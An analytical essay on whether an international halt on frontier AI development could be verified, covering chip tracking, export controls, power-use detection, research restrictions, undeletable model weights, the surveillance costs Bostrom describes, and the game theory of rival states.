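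### What exists already

Hardly any of this machinery exists for the purpose of halting AI, though parts of it are in use for other purposes.

| Step | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licensing exports of AI chips | In use, to keep chips from particular countries |
| Finding large data centers by satellite | In use |
| Finding hidden users of electricity | In use against theft and illegal growers; studied for AI chips |
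| Telling training from inference by power use | Research prototype |
| Security features that limit or report a chip's use | Partly developed |
| Rerunning declared work to check it | Designed but not in use |
| Tracking every AI chip from factory to data center | Untried |
| International register of chips | Untried |
| Foreign inspectors stationed in data centers | Untried |
| Internationally verified shutdown of chips | Untried |

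The draft agreement lists precedents for several of the untried steps. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of each other's former missile factories for 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying the vehicles that came out. Stationing inspectors in data centers would therefore be an ordinary administrative task, though a politically difficult one.

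There is no such precedent for finding out what a chip is calculating without exposing a company's secrets or its customers' data. The most convenient solution would be to build security features into the chip so that inspectors could monitor it remotely. A 2024 study that the MIRI draft relies on estimated that it would take two to five years to develop features strong enough to withstand a capable state that feared being caught. More than a year later, the drafters knew of no significant progress and saw no reason to shorten the estimate. Once the features were developed, manufacturers would still have to build new chips or modify old ones.

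### Chips that nobody can account for

*How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Three percent of those remaining chips would be enough for a hidden cluster of 100,000.

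Inspectors who know who owns a chip may also still not know where it is. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch AI identified facilities that house only 15 percent of the total. It looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, and a government that could demand sales records and tax returns would find many more of the chips. Even so, inspectors would begin with several million chips to find, mostly in places nobody has catalogued.

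Some of the missing chips were smuggled into China, probably between 100,000 and 1 million H100s according to MIRI's draft. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, they would be worth $3 billion to $31 billion. Even 100,000 would be enough to fill one of the largest data centers, but the chips are probably scattered among many buyers.

Prosecutors have caught some smugglers. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or a twentieth of MIRI's low estimate. We can't infer from one case what share of the trade the authorities stop, but a small firm could deal in thousands of chips before anyone was convicted.

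Smuggling should be harder under an agreement that tracked every chip from the factory, because officials would notice when one failed to arrive. Now they usually have to find out that a buyer lied about where the chips were going. But an unregistered chip would be worth far more to a secret project if there were no legal way to buy chips.

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not legally buy advanced American chips could also rent them in a data center in another country. The US government decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

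The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

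A "large amount" is anything above 12 million units of total processing performance, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. One H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centers that pool their resources through a network count as one data center.

Of the controls in force, the rule comes closest to regulating who uses AI chips rather than who owns them. But it is meant to hold back particular countries, and its limit would be far too high for the halt MIRI wants. At the speeds in MIRI's timetable, 760 H100s would need over four years for a run of 10^26 operations but only about 15 days for one of 10^24. The rule also depends on exporters finding out who ultimately owns their customers' customers. And it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so officials may have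 to find out what a rented chip is really being used for.

### Koonin's case against verification

That last difficulty is part of a broader argument that nobody can verify limits on AI development. Koonin (2026) makes this argument by comparing AI with nuclear weapons in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper. Steven Koonin is a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy.

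According to Koonin, inspectors can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because making them leaves so much physical evidence. States can monitor the mines, enrichment plants and reactors that supply uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and they can intercept shipments. Satellites can photograph the plants, and seismometers and air samples can reveal a test. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all evaded these controls for a time, but inspectors still had physical evidence to look for.

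Koonin argues that AI development lacks the physical signs that reveal nuclear weapons programs. It needs only commercially available chips, not fissile material, and training a model does not shake the ground or release anything into the air. Forbidden and permitted computing also use the same equipment, so a data center for advertising or weather modelling differs from one for training language models "only in degree, not in kind". In Koonin's example, an outside observer could not distinguish training a model with 70 billion weights on a rented cluster from running a weather forecast.

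The know-how is no easier to control, because researchers have published the main methods and anyone can download capable models. Koonin therefore thinks a determined developer could work from a bedroom or a bunker with only a credit card and a cloud account.

Biological weapons fall between the two cases. A programme to make them can fit into one sophisticated laboratory, but there are still clues. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Large-scale testing takes many animals or people, and a government that planned to release a disease might first vaccinate its own population. Koonin sees no such clue for AI and places it at the end of the scale where verification is weakest. AI may also make biological weapons harder to control by helping people design dangerous sequences that are missing from screening databases.

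Koonin concludes that a government can make developers in its own country more open and accountable but cannot restrain development worldwide. If that is right, no number of inspectors could make a halt nearly certain.

### What a large training run gives away

Koonin is right that the same machines can do permitted and forbidden work, but his bedroom laboratory is a poor description of frontier training. If the model in his example learned from 15 trillion tokens, training it would take about 6 × 10^24 operations. That would cost about $14 million at the prices used earlier and keep 2,000 H100s busy for five months. An individual is unlikely to be able to charge that much to a credit card, and the cloud company would know who was renting the chips. A run of 10^26 operations would need 16 times as much computing.

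Large clusters also use a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. It cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every one of these sites, even if the number has since grown several times over.

Satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. The most useful clue is the cooling equipment, which ordinary buildings don't need on that scale. Smaller sites are harder to tell from other buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size.

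Electricity companies might be able to find much smaller clusters. Dan Parshall of the Canary Institute studied whether data from the American grid could reveal a site with only 16 H100s. With cooling, it would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 typical households. It would also run day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power after closing. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, Parshall found only six whose use was nearly as steady as that of an AI cluster. An operator who simply plugged the chips in behind an ordinary business meter would therefore be easy to notice.

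Some evidence comes from real searches. Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, a seventh of what the 16-chip site would draw. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 such sites existed at the peak, each drawing roughly as much as 16 H100s with cooling. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

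If a fifth of 4,000 AI sites survived a crackdown, 800 would remain, even though that level of enforcement would be a great success for most laws. The growers were also private criminals whom the utility wanted to catch, whereas a state hiding its own project would control the utility and its data.

Clusters that share a meter with a larger user of electricity are harder to detect, and finding them would take in-person visits. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need about as many inspections as its workplace-safety agency carries out, around 30,000 a year. A government could afford that many on its own territory, but it is 1,500 times the number of challenge inspections that MIRI's draft would let foreign inspectors make in the United States. Parshall's study leaves out sites that generate their own power.

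Other evidence depends less on the size of the site. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblowers and records of each chip's movements could remain useful even if a developer spread its training over many small clusters. Suppliers of the other specialised equipment that data centers need also keep records. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. Staff on a secret project might well report it if they thought it could kill everyone, but a small project has fewer staff who might report it.

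The reply to Koonin is strongest now, while frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips. It weakens as developers get more capability from each unit of electricity. Each year, chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three, on the lowest of the estimates given earlier. If both trends continued, in about 20 months a project that needs 130 megawatts today would need less than 10, the level at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

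A treaty could slow this down by restricting research into chips and training methods. Parshall uses an estimate that training methods would improve by only 50 percent a year under rules like MIRI's. At that rate, and with no improvement in chips, the project would stay above 10 megawatts for just over six years. Koonin's bedroom laboratory is therefore a reasonable warning about the long run, though he presents it as true today.

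### Enforcement inside one country

John Villasenor, who teaches engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubted that the United States could enforce a moratorium even on its own territory, where it can pass laws and send in the police. He was replying to the open letter of 2023 in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*.

Villasenor pointed out that no federal or state agency had clear authority to order a moratorium and that companies would immediately challenge one in court. They might argue that the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information, also lets them train models on legally obtained data. He did not expect Prohibition-style raids on companies, and he thought the government lacked the staff and technology to check compliance itself. Companies and universities would therefore have to certify their own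 compliance, and officials would have no easy way to list everyone who should certify. Without an informant, violators would be "nearly impossible to detect", because data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many legal uses.

Congress could solve the problem of authority by passing a law such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, although the courts might strike it down. Officials might also have more power to search than Villasenor suggests. Parshall notes that American law protects businesses less than homes from searches, and that inspectors can get administrative warrants for commercial sites.

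The missing list is less of a problem than it was in 2023. Epoch AI has traced 78 percent of frontier AI chips to their owners without being able to force anyone to answer. A government could compare what companies declared with the records of chip makers, server manufacturers and cloud providers. There would be few suspects if the law covered only runs of more than 10^26 operations, but many more if it set a limit of 16 chips. Parshall estimates that about 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, which is roughly what a 16-chip cluster draws.

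Villasenor's point about detection is strongest for a company that trains a forbidden model in its own legal data center. The company would have a good reason to own the chips and run them all day, so no chips would be missing and its electricity use would not look suspicious. Sales records and satellites would not reveal the training, and officials would need either an informant or a reliable way to see what the chips were doing. For the latter, MIRI's system still relies on prototypes, or else on switching the chips off.

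### The odds of finding a hidden cluster

Nobody has tested a system like MIRI's, so any figure for how well it would work is a judgment. The estimates below are for the hardest case, in which a state hides a cluster from foreign inspectors. They assume that the whole system is running, that some state has a 1 percent chance of trying this each year, and that other governments stop every project they discover in time. The last column applies only if a cluster of that size is enough to build the forbidden system.

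| Hidden cluster (H100s) | Time for 10^26 operations | Chance of discovery in time | Assurance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 95% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 4 months | 80% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 40% | 74% |
| 100 | 32 years | 10% | 64% |
| 16 | 200 years | 5% | 62% |

The assurance would be 61 percent even without inspections, so the inspection system would add almost nothing against the smallest clusters. But those clusters are too slow to matter if a dangerous AI system needs 10^26 operations.

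A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because it needs a large building and heavy power lines, which take a long time to construct. Inspectors would have to find it during construction, since training could be over in 12 days. A site with 10,000 chips is close to the limit of what satellites can detect, but MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably still locate it. MIRI is unsure whether they could find clusters of 1,000 chips, which draw little more than a megawatt. To find smaller clusters, foreign inspectors would depend mostly on informants and on noticing that chips had gone missing.

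Inspectors would have a better chance of finding chips held by a private group in a country that wants to catch it, because chip sellers and electricity companies would help. In that case, inspectors might find 90 percent of clusters with 1,000 chips and perhaps half of those with 16.

To reach 99 percent assurance over 50 years on these assumptions, inspectors would have to discover 98 percent of attempts in time. They might come close if the forbidden system always needed 100,000 chips, but better AI methods would keep lowering the number of chips needed.

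Governments could gain more time by destroying the existing chips and closing the factories that make them. MIRI's draft suggests that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout, which means exceeding the limit before others could stop it. MIRI chose monitoring instead because it thought monitoring was feasible and wanted people to keep the AI services they already have.

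## Controlling research, copied models and small computers

Tracking every AI chip would not guarantee a halt to AI development, because models also improve through better algorithms and training data, which people can work on with little hardware. Anyone who has a capable model can also copy it and run it on far fewer chips than its developer used to train it. To make a halt last for decades, governments would therefore have to control research and existing models as well as large clusters.

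### Checking for forbidden research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban AI research that brings superintelligence closer, as well as research that would help people evade inspectors, such as better ways to train one model across many small sites. Some related research would stay legal but monitored. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could tell whether people were obeying such restrictions.

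Research is harder to detect than a large training run. Scher cites a 2025 study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The developers had needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations, for about half of them. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 and can perform that many operations in six days at 25 percent utilisation. Both figures are below the limits in MIRI's draft, which lets people keep 16 such chips without monitoring and perform 10^22 operations without approval. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

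However, small experiments are often not enough, because many ideas that do well in them fail in large training runs. Someone who wanted to build more advanced AI than exists today would eventually need more chips, and would then be easier to find.

Scher lists 28 methods that governments could use. A few of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, would encourage compliance without checking it.

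| What the methods target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Informants, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Inspectors may not know whom to look for |
| Declared AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, monitoring software on work devices | Staff could do forbidden work elsewhere |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, filters on what people ask models to do | Inspectors cannot check chips they have not found |
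| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security, limits on models that can do research | Ideas are small and hard to keep secret |

Scher expects informants and intelligence agencies to work best for detecting secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state laboratory would pay no fine to fund a reward, so other governments would have to provide the money.

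The list of approved training methods in MIRI's draft could also make secret research less useful. A group with a small hidden cluster might invent a better method but lack the chips to exploit it, and inspectors would notice if it tried the method in a monitored data center. A group with its own large hidden data center could use the method there without being detected. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

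Few people can do this research, which makes it easier to control. Scher's overall estimate is tens of thousands, within a range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Inspectors could regularly interview tens of thousands of people, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate. States may also keep inspectors out of classified laboratories that have nothing to do with AI, so nobody else could be sure what went on there. Lie detectors would not settle the matter, because scientists have not established that they reliably screen people, although the CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests.

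Most people and companies obey the law, and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If algorithmic progress continued at threefold a year, it would close a hundredfold gap between a legal limit and a dangerous system in about 4.2 years. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, closing the gap would take about 42 years. But researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing nine in ten of them might slow progress by much less than tenfold. If progress depended on the square root of effort, the gap would last about 13 years. Scher calls the guess speculative, and those who continued illegally might be unusually determined or have government funding.

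### When AI does the research

These methods work best while a secret project needs skilled people. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, and Scher expects it to do a substantial share, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a suitable model.

A smaller project would also have fewer people who might report it. If each member of staff had a 1 percent chance per year of becoming an informant, a project with 200 staff would have an 87 percent chance of exposure within a year, while one with five staff would have a 5 percent chance. Interviews, sting operations and watching who changes jobs would be much less useful for the same reason.

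Automation makes inspection easier in one way, because people have fewer legal and moral objections to constant monitoring of an AI system than of a person. Operators could use filters to check every request users make to a model and block those for forbidden research. AI companies already use such filters against other kinds of misuse. But users could disguise the work, and the filters would have to be on almost every cluster able to run the model.

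Governments could instead require chips to run only approved models. The closest precedent is the software that film and music companies use to prevent copying, and Scher notes its poor record. Governments could also prevent anyone from training a model that can do AI research. Scher's example is a rule that limits code to 5 percent of the training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But testers cannot yet establish the limits of a model's abilities, only what they have managed to get it to do. The rule would also come too late for models that companies already use in their own research.

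Scher, who helped write a treaty that depends on limits on research, remains unsure how easily countries could verify those limits.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

A government that trained a forbidden model and later deleted every copy could not prove to its rivals that none remained.

The difficulty applies to all ordinary data. Broadbent and Islam (2019) point out in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* that people can copy such data, so no exchange of ordinary information can prove that they have deleted it. A state that copies a file to a hidden drive before deleting it can show inspectors the same empty disks and logs as a state that made no copy.

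*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) mentions a limited exception that applies if inspectors know how much memory a device has. In the simplest version, an inspector fills the device with random data and then asks for the data back. A device with no spare memory can return it only if it has overwritten its previous contents. This would show that one machine no longer held the model, but a copy could still exist in another building.

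Quantum information is different because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam describe a way to encrypt data in quantum form so that a recipient can later prove that they have given up any chance of reading it. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) extends this kind of scheme so that people with ordinary computers can upload their data to a quantum server. Such schemes would not help with a model trained on ordinary chips, because the developer would already have had the weights in readable form.

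Training also creates many copies of a model, because developers spread it over thousands of chips and save it repeatedly. Barnett warns that even if developers kept tamper-proof logs, someone might recover the weights from physical signals the hardware gives off. The developer could do this more easily than a thief, because it has the machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

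The best alternative is to control the weights from the start. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses hardware that would keep weights locked inside it and could help other countries check promises about how a model is used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping each model in a small number of places, with security that another party could check. That security would have to stop the developer's own staff, as well as outsiders, from taking the weights, and building it to withstand the most capable states could take many years. Any lapse could defeat these controls, because the weights are a file that can be sent quickly.

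Doubt about old copies also limits what later inspections can achieve. If there is a 5 percent chance that somebody kept a dangerous model, governments cannot be more than 95 percent sure that nobody can run it, however thorough the later inspections are.

### Released and stolen weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, regulators no longer have a short list of places to search for copies. Suppose 1,000 people download a model and each has a 99 percent chance of deleting it when the law changes. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them delete it is about 1 in 23,000, and one remaining copy is enough to make more.

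*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that developers have no central way to see how people use or share a model after downloading it. Developers can put identifying marks in a model or its output, but these are harder to preserve when users control the weights. They can also look for clues in how people misuse similar models that run on company servers. These might reveal a kind of misuse but not everyone responsible for it.

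Safety training does not solve this either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users have modified thousands of published language models to disable their safeguards. Enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make them harder to remove.

Theft could have the same result as publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice or disclose a theft, and a spy agency would not announce one. Some developers had promised to protect their weights from criminal gangs and insiders, while others had made no public promise. Scher thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. If the thief shared the weights with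 only a few people, police or intelligence agencies might stop the weights from spreading further, but could not be sure they had succeeded.

Once a model has been released, a law can no longer ensure that nobody has AI of that level. The model also gives a secret project a head start, although current open models do not by themselves defeat a ban on superintelligence. The draft bans further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 operations, a tenth of its limit for new models. Sixteen unmonitored H100s at 25 percent utilisation would reach 10^23 operations in about ten months.

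### Why running a model takes so little hardware

A few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train, mainly because they process far fewer tokens. Training covers the whole data set, whereas running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token a user needs.

The model in the earlier example, with 500 billion weights in use, needs 9 × 10^25 operations to train but only about 10^12 to produce one token. Sixteen H100s running it at a twentieth of their peak speed could produce roughly 800 tokens a second, or some 50 million words a day. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of the largest open models, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes. The biggest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could therefore run a model of that size.

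This is not a problem for the draft as long as existing models are safe to use. If someone created a dangerous one, governments would have to monitor every cluster that could run it, including many they could ignore if they only had to prevent training. If the model could do AI research, even a few unmonitored copies might be enough to produce better algorithms and then a more capable successor. Barnett therefore thinks a successful halt would most likely have to stop people from training such a model.

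### When a small computer is enough

The fewer chips a dangerous system needs, the more places inspectors have to watch. The table shows how many clusters of each size people could make from the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The last column gives the highest yearly chance of a breach that each cluster could have for the world to be 99 percent sure of a 50-year halt.

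| Chips needed | Possible clusters | Allowable yearly chance for each |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 16 | 1.3 million | 1 in 6 billion |
| 1 | 20 million | 1 in 100 billion |

Most owners would never try to build a forbidden system, but inspectors cannot know in advance who would. They could put someone in each data center if there were 200 possible clusters, but with 1.3 million they would have to search ordinary offices and university buildings. If a single chip were enough, they would also have to consider home computers, which are not in Epoch AI's count, and they could be nearly sure that nobody was building one only by watching what individual people did.

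In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, explores that extreme case by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white, for inventions that do good, and some are grey, for those that do moderate harm or a mix of good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

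Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would discover the method, and governments could not remove all the glass, metal and batteries. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and no punishment could deter them, the world would lose thousands of cities.

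Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in some basic ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few would accept their own ruin to cause destruction. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

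Changing people's motives would help very little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk from such a technology by only 5 or 10 percent, because the remaining half would often still be more than enough to cause it. Punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. The remaining option is to stop people before they act, which requires what Bostrom calls "extremely effective preventive policing".

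In Bostrom's illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would take less than 1 percent of world output if it cost $140 per person each year. It would have to cover every country, since a single country without it could shelter the people it was meant to stop. Governments would also need to build it before a dangerous method became public, because they might then have only hours or days to act.

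In one respect, superintelligence on a home computer would be harder to prevent than these homemade bombs. Anyone who built a bomb would know it was a weapon, but someone might build a superintelligence sincerely believing it would cure diseases. The police would have to look for well-meaning enthusiasts as well as would-be mass murderers, and there are surely more of the enthusiasts.

### What near-total surveillance would cost

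A system that watched everyone would flag many innocent people, even if it were very accurate. If it wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each year, it would produce about 30 false alarms among 30,000 AI researchers, but 8 million among the world's 8 billion people. The police could clear most of those people quickly, but they might be tempted to jail people rather than risk releasing a real plotter. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

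The system would also be very useful to a dictator. A government might build it, promise to use it only in an emergency, and then lose power to people who ignored the promise. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". A world government with such powers could be worse still, because if a harmful ideology or an interest group captured it, people might have no way to remove it and no other country where they could see a better way to live. Bostrom suggests technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can see a recording, but leaves open how well they would work.

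Those dangers also affect how long a halt would last. Surveillance of citizens does not restrain the officials who run it, and a regime that could monitor every computer could secretly exempt its own. Bostrom therefore adds a second requirement, global governance strong enough to control states. Even with both surveillance and global governance in place, Bostrom claims protection only against "most" vulnerabilities.

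AI might reduce the intrusion. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal for AI inspectors that could examine everything but report only violations, so that states would not have to reveal their secrets to one another. They also cite an argument that people would widely sabotage mass surveillance unless it respected their privacy. But they note that researchers keep finding ways to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. They thought the public was unlikely to accept such a system for the sake of AI alone.

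*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the problem Bostrom describes would arise at all. It objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we need not assume technology will keep advancing. The first objection is weak against a technology that one person can use, and weaker still if the builder means well. The second matters more here, since a halt is an attempt to stop one technology from advancing. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another critical essay, acknowledges in the discussion below it that Bostrom offers a reason for surveillance, not an overall verdict on it. Bostrom writes that his paper does not judge the overall balance, and he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as closer oversight of certain biology laboratories.

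### Why an early ban could be narrower

Supporters of a ban reply that governments would need such surveillance only if they waited. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban made today would not be particularly invasive because frontier development needs so many specialised chips and so much electricity. It suggests that people may be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years, but only if governments let chips and algorithms keep improving. The ban would also apply to governments, so they would not gain a powerful technology denied to everyone else.

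*Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the same companion, adds that most people do not keep dozens of top AI chips at home and would hardly notice a ban. They could keep using existing chatbots, and medical AI could have an exemption with proper oversight. It also notes that every American state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam.

This is a good answer for chips. Inspecting a few hundred large data centers would be far less intrusive than watching billions of people, and existing powers over companies would cover much of it. The argument is weaker for research. To keep the laptop from becoming powerful enough, governments would have to hold back algorithms, and about half of the innovations in Scher's example were developed with fewer than eight H100s. Ordinary people might notice little, but tens of thousands of researchers could have inspectors reading their code, monitoring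 software on their computers and officials deciding what they can publish. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate science. MIRI's draft also acknowledges some risk of authoritarian abuse, though its authors think the risk is lower than on the current path.

A narrow ban could stay narrow only while those restrictions worked. At the current level of research effort, a single H100 could replace a 10^26-operation training run in about nine years. If the ban cut that effort to a tenth, the wait would grow to about 86 years if progress slowed in proportion to effort, or 27 if it slowed with the square root of effort. After that, governments would have to choose between much wider surveillance and much less assurance that the ban was being followed.

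### Which losses governments could undo

Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could recover from each.

| Type of loss | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | People defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; they cannot track new ones | |
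| Effective limits on training | | Distributed training spreads; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need less training compute |
| Containment of dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run without people |
| Political conditions | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; governments fail to deter or punish violations | Society comes to depend on AI; world politics changes | |

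These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and Barnett gives no method for them and doesn't define "difficult". Barnett works for MIRI, which argues for a halt, and the idea that time is running out supports its case. Barnett also admits that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it.

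The ratings for dangerous models are nevertheless well founded, because they depend mainly on how easily people can copy a file and how hard it is to prove they have deleted it. The rating for algorithms is nearly as well founded. Nobody can withdraw a published method, although some unpublished know-how might disappear as researchers retire.

The hardware ratings are less certain. Barnett describes the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse in the table, but says in the text that their widespread distribution might be effectively irreversible. Reversal could also be easier than the table suggests if governments controlled new production, since old chips wear out and become outdated. Old chips would still be dangerous if better algorithms made them sufficient for a forbidden system.

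The political losses that Barnett calls "reversible" could take a long time to reverse. A new government might accept inspections that the last one refused, but Barnett does not estimate how long that would take. The delay matters because, in Barnett's analysis, eight of the other 14 losses could lead directly to a dangerous model, and two of those eight count as reversible. A state that kept inspectors out for two years before letting them back in might have trained a dangerous model in the meantime, and it could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

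## Getting rival states to comply and to go on complying

A state that wants to keep inspectors out usually can, because no higher authority can compel it to admit them. A halt is therefore only as reliable as the least willing state that can build the forbidden system. Suppose the United States and China each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a treaty each year, and a third state with enough chips has a 2 percent chance each year. The halt then has about a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years. If the United States and China were certain to comply, that chance would rise by less than half a percentage point.

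For now, the United States and China have most of the AI chips and nearly all the leading AI companies, so a halt depends mainly on whether each would stop and whether each would believe the other had stopped.

### A game between two states

Grace's game for AI developers assumed a 50 percent chance of disaster. Governments are more likely to argue over smaller chances, and much of what they stand to win is power over each other. Suppose that the first state to build superintelligence gains 10 units of power and its rival loses 10, unless there is a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent, and it would harm both states equally. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses of power average out to zero. The average results for one of the states are:

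| | If a catastrophe costs each state 50 | If a catastrophe costs each state 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state races | 4 | −11 |
| Only its rival races | −14 | −29 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 50, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states race and end up with −5, although they would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 200, each state does best by copying its rival, as Grace's players did at a 50 percent chance of disaster. This is a coordination problem, in which either both hold back or both race.

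Let V be the value of the prize, D the harm from a catastrophe and p the probability of a catastrophe. Fear turns the dilemma into a coordination problem when pD is greater than (1 − p)V, which in this example means D is above 90. Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, that cooperation can be stable if the risk outweighs the advantage of being first.

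Katzke and Futerman (2024) think rival states already face a coordination problem, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions that lead some Americans to favour a race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If so, they argue, a race could provoke a war between great powers or end with nobody in control of the AI, so both states should prefer an agreement.

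Even then, each state has to trust the other. In this game, a state should hold back only if its confidence that the rival will also hold back is at least

(1 − p)V ÷ pD

If a catastrophe costs 100, the state needs to be 90 percent sure that its rival will hold back. At a cost of 200 it needs to be 45 percent sure, and at 1,000 only 9 percent. If the required certainty is above 100 percent, no amount of trust is enough, and the states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections are most useful in the cases in between, where a state would like to hold back but doubts its rival. In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival has stopped is not enough, so each state also needs to expect some punishment for racing.

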